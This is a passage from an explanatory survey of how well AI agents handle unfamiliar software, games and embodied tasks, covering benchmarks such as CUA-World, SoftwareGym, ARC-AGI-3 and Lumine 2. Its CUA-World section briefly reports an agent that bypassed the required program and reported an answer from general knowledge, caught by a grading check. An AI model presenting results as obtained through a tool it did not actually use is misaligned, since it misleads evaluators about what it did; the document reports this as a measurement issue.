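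One task uses AstroImageJ, a program for analyzing astronomical images. The agent receives a sequence of real images of the star WASP-12 from one night in January 2016. It has to determine whether a planet passed in front of the star, and estimate the planet's size:

1. It loads the image sequence.
2. It selects WASP-12 and several comparison stars. Haze dims all of them together, so dividing by the comparison stars removes its effect.
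3. It plots the star's brightness over time and looks for a dip.
4. It fits a curve to the dip and reads off the depth, midpoint and duration. The answer key gives a depth of about 1.4% and a duration of about 2.7 hours.
5. It calculates the radius. The planet blocks a share of the starlight equal to the ratio of the two disks' areas, so its radius is √0.014 × 1.599 ≈ 0.189 solar radii, or roughly 1.84 Jupiter radii. The answer key has about 1.79, which is close enough for any sensible tolerance.
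6. It saves the findings in a text file.

An agent can fail here because it does not know what comparison stars are for, misreads a noisy curve, runs out of steps, or cannot find the right command in AstroImageJ. Only the last of these failures clearly results from unfamiliar software.

An AI model scores each attempt using a weighted checklist and the answer key. On 60 sample attempts, it agreed with human graders 93.3% of the time. A separate check gives zero to agents that bypass the program. In one epidemiology task, an agent mistyped a number, so the program displayed a wrong result, but the agent still reported the right answer. It had evidently worked out the answer from general knowledge, and without the check this would have counted as skill with the software.

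Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on the regular test tasks, completed 22.6% of them. Its success rate was modestly higher in general-purpose programs (25.6%) than in specialized ones (19.9%). A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the collection completed 6.4% and 2.2%, respectively. Specialized tasks may be harder in themselves, so these differences may overstate the effect of unfamiliarity.

CUA-World also includes 200 especially long tasks, one per program. GPT-5.4 completed 3.0% of them with a limit of 500 steps and $5 per task. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the spending cap and allowed 2,000 steps, it completed 27.5%, the best result in the study. It averaged 242 steps and about $18 per task, so the $5 cap had been the tighter limit. An AI agent wrote these tasks after studying where earlier attempts had failed, with instructions to make them harder. The 27.5% therefore reflects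 performance on deliberately difficult tasks, in both common and obscure software.

A training experiment is more informative about novelty. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the small model on a quarter of the programs, then tested it on new tasks in all of them. Its average partial score rose from 16.7 to 24.2 in the programs it had trained on, and from 12.3 to 14.1 in the held-out ones. The gap between the two groups grew from 4.4 points to 10.1, so nearly half of the final gap existed before training.

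A better measure compares the result with what the same model achieves after training on all 200 programs:

recovery = (*S*_part − *S*₀) / (*S*_all − *S*₀),

where *S*₀ is the score before training, *S*_part the score after training on some of the programs, and *S*_all the score after training on all of them. With a quarter or half of the programs in training, recovery was 65–87% in those programs and only 22–27% in the held-out ones. The held-out figure compares the same tasks in the same programs, so their difficulty cannot explain it. Training on everything also gave the model two to four times as much data, which may account for some of the shortfall. Still, most of what this model could have gained in a program required practice in that program. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that larger models may generalize better, but they did not test this.

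### Training on invented programs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained much better transfer in *SoftwareGym*. They had AI agents design, write and repair 182 desktop programs in twelve categories, including mail clients, image editors and spreadsheets. To keep the designs from becoming too similar, they required different layouts and measured how much the interfaces differed in structure. The average program cost about $71. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on successful attempts at tasks in these programs and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks.

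The measure was Pass@3, the share of tasks that the model completed in at least one of three attempts. It gives higher scores than an ordinary success rate, since a task with a 25% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% chance of at least one success. Training on the invented programs raised Pass@3 from 41.39% to 56.97%, although it used none of OSWorld's programs or tasks. Training on OSWorld's own programs raised it to 61.48%, so the invented programs produced 78% of the gain that OSWorld's own programs did.

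OSWorld, which Jin and colleagues call "strictly out-of-domain", tests the model on new programs with familiar functions. Of the 182 invented programs, 121 belong to eight categories that OSWorld also covers, and together they include every major group of functions in the corresponding real programs. A model that has learned to delete a message in several invented mail clients has little left to learn in Thunderbird. In CUA-World, a held-out program might be the only one of its kind, which may be why recovery there was so much lower, though the larger model and the different measure could also have contributed.

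Transfer was uneven even between similar programs. After training on the invented software, the model's Pass@3 rose from 28% to 59% in Chrome and from 30% to 61% in the VS Code editor. In Calc, the LibreOffice spreadsheet, it rose only from 28% to 32%, compared with 45% after training on OSWorld's programs.

Jin and colleagues also ran established models on 120 tasks in twelve of the invented programs. These tasks contain distractors and objects that the agent must leave alone, so a general drop in scores would be unsurprising. Nearly every model scored lower than on OSWorld, but the drops varied widely. EvoCUA-32B, a specialized computer-use model, fell from 67.6% on OSWorld to 35.0%, while Kimi K2.5, a general model, fell only from 63.5% to 62.5%. A uniform rise in difficulty would not have reversed their order. Overspecialization in OSWorld's programs could explain EvoCUA's fall, but some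 general models also fell heavily, including Qwen3.7-Plus, which went from 67.6% to 38.3%. Only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not fall, with GPT-5.5 rising from 71.3% to 73.3%.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

The obvious remedy is the matched comparison described earlier, giving agents the same task in a familiar program and an unfamiliar one. ComponentBench's *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents* applies this idea to single interface elements, under the motto "Same task. Different interface." It has 2,910 tasks covering 97 types of component. Each task also has "cold" and "warm" recordings of people, presumably made before and after practice, which help show whether an interface is awkward for people as well as agents.

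Even this comparison can mislead, because one program may need three clicks where another needs ten. A crossover design deals with that. Train model A on program 1 and model B on program 2, and then test both models on both programs. Suppose that practice in a program adds *f* points to a model's score there, and that general skill and the difficulty of the program each add or subtract a fixed amount. Then

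*f* = ½[(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)].

The program's difficulty cancels within each pair of brackets because both models are tested on the same program. Any gap in general skill between the models cancels when the two bracketed differences are added.

Jin and colleagues did not present their experiment this way, but they collected the numbers needed:

| Training programs | Pass@3 on OSWorld | Pass@3 on the invented programs |
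|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld's | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Invented | 57.0% | 40.0% |

Practicing on the set of programs used in the test, rather than on the other set, raised scores by an average of ½[(61.5 − 57.0) + (40.0 − 33.3)], or about 5.6 percentage points. Training on the *other* set raised the scores by 15.6 and 7.5 points, so most of the benefit carried over to programs that the model had not practiced on. The estimate is rough because it rests on differences of 11 tasks on OSWorld and eight in the invented programs. It applies to new programs with familiar functions. Nobody appears to have run a comparable crossover on a video editor and a circuit designer.

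The opposite experiment keeps the software fixed and varies the difficulty. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* did this with 25 tasks in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits. A leading agent passed four, all of which involved editing a single component in an existing diagram. It passed none of the 16 tasks that required building a diagram from scratch. If the four passes had been distributed at random among the 25 tasks, the chance of none falling among those 16 would be about 1%. Reporting only the 16% average for "specialized software" would hide this pattern. The agent could make small edits in KiCad, and its failures were mostly due to the size of the job.

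Sometimes a particular action is unfamiliar, rather than a whole program. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, a Microsoft study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, found that a relatively small share of complex, varied interactions caused a disproportionate share of advanced models' failures. Its benchmark, CUActSpot, tests actions such as dragging and drawing on text, tables, canvases and photographs, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly tested clicks on buttons. The researchers suspect that such actions are rare in training data. Consistent with this, their 4-billion-parameter model outperformed open models several times its size after training on generated examples.

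This would explain why the agents in OSExpert-Eval failed at precise actions in GIMP and LibreOffice. It may also explain part of the GauntletBench result, because video editing and 3D modeling programs tend to require a lot of dragging on a canvas. If so, an agent could improve sharply in a program it had never used just by practicing dragging in other programs.

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. *OS-Omni* is a recent test with 48 tasks on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. The agents worked from screenshots alone. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, completed 68.5% of the tasks. People completed 77.3%, and their attempts took about 68 steps on average. The two smallest models, Qwen 3.8 27B and 9B, completed almost none of the tasks.

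For 180 of the 300 tasks, the team wrote its own programs, including ones for banking, shopping, ride-hailing and 3D editing. Even if Claude had completed all of the other 120 tasks, it would have needed to complete nearly half of these 180 to reach its overall score. A new interface alone evidently does not prevent the best current models from completing tasks, at least when the program resembles a familiar kind of software.

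Agents trailed far behind people on iOS and macOS, though the tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard. People completed about 75% of them on iOS and 80% on macOS, close to their average for the whole set. The controls on iOS may explain part of the gap, since adding a calendar entry can require spinning picker wheels on a phone, while a desktop computer uses a simple dialog box.

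## Tests on games whose rules the agent must discover

The tests on unseen software all told the agent what to achieve. A game can require the agent to discover both the rules and the goal. But game tests vary greatly in how much the agent must work out, and some explain the rules in the prompt.

### The argument that language models fail at new games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues make the best-known case for games as tests of general intelligence, in a paper summarized in NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. Games differ enormously in their mechanics and goals, and together they require spatial reasoning, long-term planning, social intuition and learning by trial and error. Designers also design games around human common sense, so people can learn a new one quickly. Games also suit computer-use agents. Google DeepMind (2026),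 for example, built its game-playing agent SIMA to use only the player's screen, keyboard and mouse.

Togelius and his colleagues argue that AI's famous victories are weak evidence of this kind of adaptability. Systems that learn by trial and error play one game millions of times and can fail when its colors or positions change. Systems that plan ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games cannot provide. Language models learned mainly from text, with few records of what happens in a game after each action. When they do well at a famous game, they often depend on tools that engineers built for it, and they do much worse without those tools. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper's prediction that when a language model faces an unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure."

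The paper also proposes testing whether an AI system can win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them, in about as much playing time as a person needs. Popular Science reports that one kind of trial-and-error learner may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually figure out even new mechanics in under ten hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, because figuring out a game's mechanics takes less time than finishing it.

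Most of the early evidence supported Togelius. When researchers tested the computer-use agents of early 2025 on Wordle and two other simple games, the agents made mistakes, as people do, but got stuck where people recovered. Togelius co-wrote *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark that can generate new games to limit overfitting. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he described how language models did on an updated game benchmark, probably this one: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on 100 generated games, and the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of them.

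These results concern models from 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. They do not show whether the models failed because they could not work out the rules or only because they reacted too slowly, misjudged distances or pressed the wrong keys.

### GameWorld: explained rules and two ways to act

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these causes in *GameWorld*, using a benchmark of 170 tasks across 34 browser games. The games range from puzzles to running games that demand constant reactions, and include 2048, Minesweeper, Pac-Man and a copy of Minecraft. A script reads each game's internal state to judge the result, so the score does not depend on another model's interpretation of the screen.

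Each model could play through one of two interfaces, and those with built-in computer use played through both:

- A computer-use agent outputs raw mouse and keyboard operations.
- A "generalist" agent chooses from named game actions, such as "jump" or "move left". A fixed program translates each one into the corresponding key press or click.

In both cases the agent sees a screenshot and may give only one command per step. This limit matters for a fair comparison because a named action that combined several moves would leave the agent less to plan.

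The team tested 18 combinations of model and interface. It recorded the success rate and a score called progress, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent got toward the target. For example, an agent that collected 15 of the 20 coins a task required could score 0.75 for progress but still fail the task. The agents often made meaningful partial progress, but even the best was far from matching human performance or completing tasks reliably.

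Ouyang and colleagues found similar bottlenecks whether agents chose named actions or had to aim and press keys, which suggests that aiming and key presses were not the main obstacle. With both interfaces, agents were relatively good at games of quick reaction and symbolic reasoning, but weak at basic timing, navigation and coordinating a long series of actions. The interfaces did differ in how agents coped with a longer record of past moves and how reliably they followed instructions about valid commands.

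Repeated runs of the whole benchmark gave similar overall scores, which suggests that the overall score is reliable, but results on any single game may not be. For example, if an agent had an independent 30% chance of success at each of the 170 tasks, its overall success rate would have a standard deviation of only √(0.3 × 0.7 / 170), or about 3.5 percentage points, even though the outcome of each task would be largely a matter of luck.

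The games normally pause while the model thinks. In a variant called GameWorld-RT they keep running, so a character may fall off a platform while the model deliberates for two seconds. Ouyang and colleagues treat real-time play as a separate challenge because more reasoning can improve a decision but also delay it until it is too late. A model that understands the game well may therefore score low on GameWorld-RT because it is slow.

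GameWorld does not test whether agents can discover rules, because its prompt explains each game's rules, controls and goal, and many of the games are famous. Familiarity is also a problem for *FlashAdventure*, a set of 34 old story games. Agents did badly in GameWorld even when given the rules, so a bad result in a game without instructions does not by itself show that the agent failed to discover the rules.

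### ARC-AGI-3: no instructions and no stated goal

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed a benchmark that removes most of the difficulty of seeing and clicking. Its report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes small turn-based games, each with at least six levels. The player must work out what the objects are, what the controls do and how to win.

It is not a desktop test. There are no windows or menus, and the harness passes the game to the model directly. A turn works as follows:

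1. The model receives a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. If something moved, it may receive a short series of frames showing the animation.
2. It chooses one action. Depending on the game, the options are some of five keys, an undo action, and the selection of one cell by its coordinates.
3. The game applies the action and returns the next frame. Nothing changes while the model is thinking.
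4. The level ends when the player meets the hidden winning condition, and the next level builds on what the player has learned.

Selecting a cell means choosing one of 4,096 positions with exact coordinates, which is much easier than clicking a small icon in a screenshot. The first level is a tutorial, and a player can sometimes pass it by luck. The foundation tested the later levels with up to a million random actions to check that random play would not succeed.

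The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas that people acquire early in life, for example that objects persist, collide and can lie inside one another. The designers also tried to make the games unlike existing ones.

To check that two games in the collection differ, the foundation asks whether a single program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. If *L* is the length of a program, two games A and B are too similar when

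*L*(both) ≤ ½ [*L*(A) + *L*(B)].

This is a weak requirement if it refers to the shortest possible programs. Any program that solves both games also solves each one, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to A or to B. The inequality can hold only if one program of the same length solves both, which would make the games nearly identical. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so the check may catch more in practice. The human designers' judgment and the secrecy of the test games probably do more to ensure novelty.

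### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns, using the number of actions as its unit. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the agent took to complete it. The score is

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people and no credit for an unfinished level. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. The benchmark then averages across levels and games.

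The report gives three reasons for counting actions. It penalizes agents that try everything blindly. It rewards those that learn from little experience and so run fewer risks. It also allows a direct comparison with people, who cannot report how many tokens they used.

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline harder to match than the typical participant's performance. However, the foundation paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to finish games but not to save moves, and might have used fewer actions if they had been trying to. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people can solve every game,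 not that each participant solved them all.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. Because the scoring squares an agent's efficiency relative to people, an agent that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people would score only 1%. The early scores show that models learned these games very inefficiently or not at all, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

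### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got an almost perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, which differ in what information the model keeps from one request to the next.

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the game and lets it carry notes forward, but the model has to decide what to write down. Any reasoning left out of the visible notes is lost. Astra wrote very compact notes in a shorthand it invented. One line recorded a plan to extend one colored mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1. Other notes recorded which cell operated which control.

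The second harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Astra can then build on its earlier thinking without having to write it all out. The foundation ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks:

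| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made a far larger difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The differences within the right-hand column are small and follow no clear order, so the 99.9% at high effort is probably not meaningfully better than the 98.6% at maximum effort.

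In the left-hand column, low reasoning effort did worse than none, and ARC Prize does not explain why. A model with no hidden reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the standard harness preserves. A little hidden reasoning might then do harm by moving useful conclusions out of the notes, so that they are lost. This is a guess, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The better memory also saved time and money, because Astra had to rediscover less of what it had already worked out. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, its runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster overall. The best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

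At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that efficiency was closer to all or nothing, as leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood how a game worked. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

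Efficiency in actions doesn't measure thinking time, however, because a model can work through many possibilities between moves without increasing its action count. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, this test set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid people around $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How to read the result

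The foundation thinks the standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The foundation also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of whether Astra can discover rules, because the human participants also kept their unwritten thoughts between moves. A model that forgets its hypothesis about a key and has to test the key again may be good at learning games but bad at taking notes. The standard result still matters, since many real jobs involve handing over work through written notes. Neither harness gave Astra game-specific tools, so the objection that language models succeed only with such tools does not apply.

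ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one with rules for combat and another to predict the patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The foundation does not compare these runs with the human results because the human participants had no such tools.

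It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games were. The test set is "semi-private": the foundation keeps the games secret but lets trusted partners, mostly large AI companies, run their models on them. Push to Talk reports a small chance that information leaks this way. The foundation has another set that runs only on its own servers, but entrants have to submit their code, so a model that OpenAI keeps on its own machines presumably can't be tested on it.

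Even if the secret games never leak, a developer could generate huge numbers of similar ones, have a model solve them, and train on the successful attempts. The foundation describes this method in its report and suspects that something like it happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct ARC color numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The format of ARC-AGI-3 and a set of sample games had been public for about six months by the time Astra was tested.

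If OpenAI trained Astra on many such games, the result would still be impressive, because Astra would have learned a general method for working out the rules of small grid games. But the result would not show that Astra could do the same in a different kind of environment. In Chollet's terms, the individual games were very probably new to the system, but OpenAI had ample opportunity to prepare it for games of this type.

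The foundation regards Astra as a sudden large advance and meaningful progress toward generalization, but does not claim that it has human-level general intelligence. Unlike most of the real world, the games have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite goals.

Even so, leading language models no longer face "almost certain failure" on unseen games of this kind. Togelius's proposed test uses commercial games, which are far longer, run in real time and have much more complicated graphics. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately omits nearly all of those difficulties.

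### Lumine 2 and full-length games

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that plays full-length commercial games from the screen alone. It is a small model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. It receives a screenshot and outputs a keyboard or mouse action five times per second while the game keeps running. Its memory holds the last 24 seconds of play in full and up to 15 earlier pieces of its own reasoning, which reach back several minutes.

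The agent Lumine 2 finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a science-fiction role-playing game, in 23.7 hours, compared with roughly 27.3 hours for an average player (Faisal, 2026, *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*). It also finished *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23 hours. Lumine 2 had trained on recordings of such games, so these results are not evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar one.

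The 14 of the 35 evaluation games that were absent from the agent's training are more relevant. The developers released the model along with 8,788 hours of gameplay data, so outsiders can check much of what the agent practiced on, which they can't do with Astra. But the records have an important gap, because the underlying Qwen model had already learned from a great deal of text, which may well include guides to popular games.

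These games varied a lot in how unfamiliar they were. *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077*, was the least unfamiliar. Lumine 2 completed the expansion's main story without having seen any of it in training. The missions and places were new, but the controls, menus and combat were largely those of the main game, so a player who has spent 20 hours in that game has few rules left to discover. This is closest to what Chollet calls local generalization, though over an unusually long task.

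*Honkai: Star Rail* is a larger step because an agent has to learn a different combat system. CGMagazine's *What's Next After Five Years of HoYoverse* describes the game as a turn-based role-playing game, whereas players of *Genshin Impact*, which Lumine 2 trained on, fight in real time. But the same company makes both games, and *Star Rail* has been out since 2023, long enough for players to have written about every part of it. The first version of the agent, *Lumine* (2025), had already completed the five-hour opening chapter of *Star Rail* after training on *Genshin Impact*. Success was therefore predictable by the time of Lumine 2, and its developers may have had the game in mind while they worked.

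*Phantom Blade Zero*, a martial arts action game, is the best candidate for a game that nobody could have studied in advance. According to Global Times' *Following Black Myth*, it had been on sale for only a month in late November 2026. The underlying model predates the release, so it cannot have learned from guides that players wrote afterwards. However, the genre is familiar. Lumine 2 played other action games with swords, dodges and powerful opponents, including *Black Myth: Wukong*, and much of what works in one probably works in the next. The game therefore seems similar to SoftwareGym's invented mail clients and spreadsheets, which are new programs with familiar functions.

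None of the three required the kind of discovery that ARC-AGI-3 does. Commercial games teach their controls, mark the next destination and tell the player what to do there. Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026) reports that Lumine 2 also receives a separate system prompt for each game and an instruction for the task. If those prompts list the keys or explain the mechanics, the agent has even less to discover.

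Progress in the unseen games is also hard to judge. Zou reports "hours of meaningful progress", but Faisal notes that the published material gives no success rates for individual games and no count of retries. Those hours might have been steady progress or repeated failures with some progress among them. Knowing how long a person takes to play the same stretch of each game would make the results much easier to interpret.

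The analysis of failures is more informative. Zou finds that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck. The recurring problems are with memory and learning during play, for instance learning from what the agent saw and did earlier in the same game. Togelius and his colleagues had made a very similar prediction, arguing that language models lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over extended interaction. Better memory also took Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%, but in games that people usually finish within minutes, and keeping track of 20 hours of play is much harder.

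### A famous game with extra information

By contrast, Astra had help with two known weaknesses in its run through *Portal*, a first-person puzzle game from 2007. The game paused while the model was thinking, which removed the pressure of real time. The harness also gave it position data in addition to the picture, which replaced some of the judgments about three-dimensional space that agents found so hard in GauntletBench.

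*Portal* is also among the most thoroughly documented puzzle games, with written solutions to every room, so Astra may have known the rules and many of the answers before it started. Such a run can show that a model can carry out a long plan in a three-dimensional world, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can learn new rules. A small grid puzzle that nobody outside the foundation has seen is a better test of that than a famous game.

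No system has yet passed Togelius's own test. Lumine 2 comes closest in form because it plays in real time using the ordinary screen and controls, but making some hours of progress in each of 14 unseen games is well short of being able to win any game in the top 100. Astra has been much better at discovering rules, but in far simpler environments. Nobody appears to have tested a model as capable as Astra on a large set of newly released commercial games, in real time and without special prompts, and compared its playing time with that of people.

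## Physical tasks presented as computer programs

A program can display a scan of a real room and provide keys for moving through it, much as a first-person game such as *Portal* does with its three-dimensional world. An agent built for office software can then attempt tasks that usually belong to robotics. Aggarwal and Welleck tried this with the building-navigation program described earlier and three others, and entered four competitions at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision. They conclude that computer-use agents can already be "embodied generalists", able to handle many kinds of task in physical environments. Their results are good evidence that such an agent can find its way around a scene and point at the right object, but little evidence that it could pick the object up.

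### One agent, four programs

The agent was Gemini 3.5 Flash or Gemini 3.6 Flash, two of Google's faster models, in a minimal harness. Aggarwal and Welleck did not tune the agent for any of the competitions, and changed only the program from one to the next:

- VLNVerse is the building-navigation task, which the agent performs from a first-person view.
- In DialNav, it sees a panorama with numbered exits and exchanges messages with a guide, which is another AI model that knows the destination.
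- In OpenSUN3D, it has to mark the part of a scanned room that a person would touch to perform some action.
- In MeViSv2-Text, it has to mark every object in a video that fits a description of how the object moves.

The OpenSUN3D program shows how the agent and the software divide the work. If the task is to open a drawer, an attempt can go like this:

1. The agent reads the task and receives reference videos of the room. The program displays the scan as a cloud of colored points.
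2. The agent clicks a shortcut that takes the camera to a position from one of the videos, then moves and turns until it has a clear view of the drawer.
3. It clicks the handle, and the program finds the visible scan point under the cursor.
4. PinPoint3D, a specialist model inside the program, proposes a mask, meaning the set of points that make up the handle. A second specialist model, VOLT, proposes parts of the scene that people could use for the action.
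5. The program shows each proposal from four viewpoints. If a mask spills onto the front of the drawer, the agent can click there to exclude that area.
6. The agent saves the masks it accepts and presses the submit button.

### The competition results

| Competition | Place | Measure | Agent's entry | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | 1st | AP50: accuracy of masks, with at least 50% overlap required | 25.88 | 21.45 |
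| OpenSUN3D | 1st | AP25: the same, with at least 25% overlap required | 36.52 | 26.50 |
| MeViSv2-Text | 2nd | Final score: quality of masks, averaged with accuracy in judging whether any object fits | 86.72 | 90.81 |
| DialNav | 3rd | Share of attempts that end at the destination | 65.26 | not given |
| VLNVerse | 6th | Share of attempts that end within three meters of the target, averaged over two tracks | 87.30 | 90.70 |

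OpenSUN3D measures overlap by dividing the number of points that the predicted and correct masks share by the number in at least one of them. If each mask has 100 points and they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or about 43%, which passes the 25% threshold but not the 50% one. Average precision, the "AP" in the name, then combines how many of the proposed masks are correct with how many of the right regions they cover.

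The agent led by ten points at the looser threshold and by about four at the stricter one. A click on the right handle can pass the looser test even if the outline is rough, so the agent's advantage probably came more from finding the right part than from tracing it. All the scores were low.

In MeViSv2-Text, the agent finished ahead of an entry with better masks because it more often recognized when nothing in the video fitted the description. It was right in 88.89% of these cases, compared with 83.33% for the other entry. These percentages equal 16/18 and 15/18, so if the test had only 18 such videos, the two scores differed by one video.

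The navigation entries also did well on route quality. In VLNVerse, the agent followed the reference routes more closely than all but two of the 74 entries. In DialNav, it scored 52.87 on a version of the success rate that reduces credit for detours, so that a route twice as long as necessary counts half. That score is 81% of its plain success rate of 65.26, so its successful routes were not much longer than necessary.

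### How much of each score belongs to the agent

VLNVerse, a navigation competition, is the clearest case because the agent did nearly all of the navigation itself. The program contained no specialist model, so the agent had to recognize landmarks, choose a route and decide when to stop. It did not have to cope with slipping wheels or people in the way, as a real robot would, because the viewer carried out each movement exactly.

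In DialNav, Aggarwal and Welleck gave the guide the destination, an atlas of the scene and previews of possible routes. The guide had to infer the agent's position from the agent's descriptions and then give directions. Either model could therefore have caused a failed attempt, and a better guide might raise the score without any change to the agent.

In the other two competitions, specialist models drew the masks, while the agent decided where to look, what to click and which results to keep. The OpenSUN3D program used a version of VOLT trained on SceneFun3D, the dataset that supplies the competition's tasks, so this part of the entry was working within its training distribution. In MeViSv2-Text, the masks came from SAM3, a model that outlines objects and follows them through a video. But at least half of that score depends on judging whether any object fits the description, which the agent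 did.

Rival teams could presumably use specialist models too, so first place suggests that the agent used its tools well. Measuring the agent's contribution directly would require running the specialists without it, for example by always accepting VOLT's top proposal. Aggarwal and Welleck report no such run. A general model does not always improve on the specialist it directs. In *Claude plays robotics*, a report from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models supervise a specialist model that controlled a robot arm. The combination did worse overall than the specialist alone, although the strongest language models helped with tasks that the specialist could not do by itself.

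The controls also solve part of the problem for the agent. A shortcut to a useful camera position spares it a search through a cluttered scan, and four views of a mask reveal mistakes that a single view would hide. In Chollet's terms, some of the credit belongs to the developers. Such help can matter a lot. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a test in which twelve leading models wrote programs to control robots. Even the top models failed without ready-made functions designed by people, although extra computation and better harnesses narrowed the gap.

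### Clicking or written commands

Aggarwal and Welleck also replaced the graphical interface with a text interface that offered the same operations, and compared the two on validation tasks from each competition:

| Competition | Text interface | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| DialNav | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| OpenSUN3D | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| MeViSv2-Text | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores are within four points of each other, and each interface scored higher twice. Even the four-point difference in DialNav may be due to chance. With 100 independent attempts per interface and a success rate of about 65%, the difference in score between two equally good interfaces would have a standard deviation of nearly seven points.

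This is good for the method because it means researchers can put a task on the screen without making it much harder. But it weakens Aggarwal and Welleck's explanation, which attributes their results to skills that agents already use on ordinary software, namely locating targets, pointing at them precisely and exploring. If Gemini does equally well with written commands, practice with a mouse may have contributed little, and the model's general ability to interpret images and plan may have been enough. The comparison does not settle this, because an agent using the text interface presumably still had to choose points in an image for some tasks.

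It is also unclear how unfamiliar the tasks were. The programs were new, and an office agent does not normally look for drawer handles in a scan. But Google may well have trained Gemini on images of rooms and questions about where things are in them, so the skills required may not have been new to it.

### A trained robot model

Aggarwal and Welleck make the bolder prediction that a single general model will eventually control robots too. To support it, they trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an ordinary model for text and images, to operate two simulated robot arms in a gift-box task. They also trained π0.5, a dedicated robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, on the same 1,000 demonstrations. Many robot models have a special component for producing continuous movements, but Qwen output its movements as text.

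Qwen succeeded in 56% of attempts and π0.5 in 59%, over 1,000 new instances. The difference is only about 1.4 standard deviations, so the two models may be equally good. Qwen took about 0.4 seconds to produce an action, which was fast enough for this simulation, where a new camera image arrived every second. Aggarwal and Welleck expect plain text to be too slow for a humanoid robot, which has many more motors.

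The experiment shows that a general model can learn to control robot arms about as well as a dedicated one from the same data. It does not show transfer, because both models had already practiced the same two tasks, and the test used new instances of those tasks. Qwen also did not operate a program with a mouse and keyboard. To find out whether computer use helps, researchers could train one of two identical models on computer use and then see which learns the gift-box task from fewer demonstrations.

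### Controlling a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer, because it used general-purpose models that practiced each task only five times. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. After the practice episodes, a model could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

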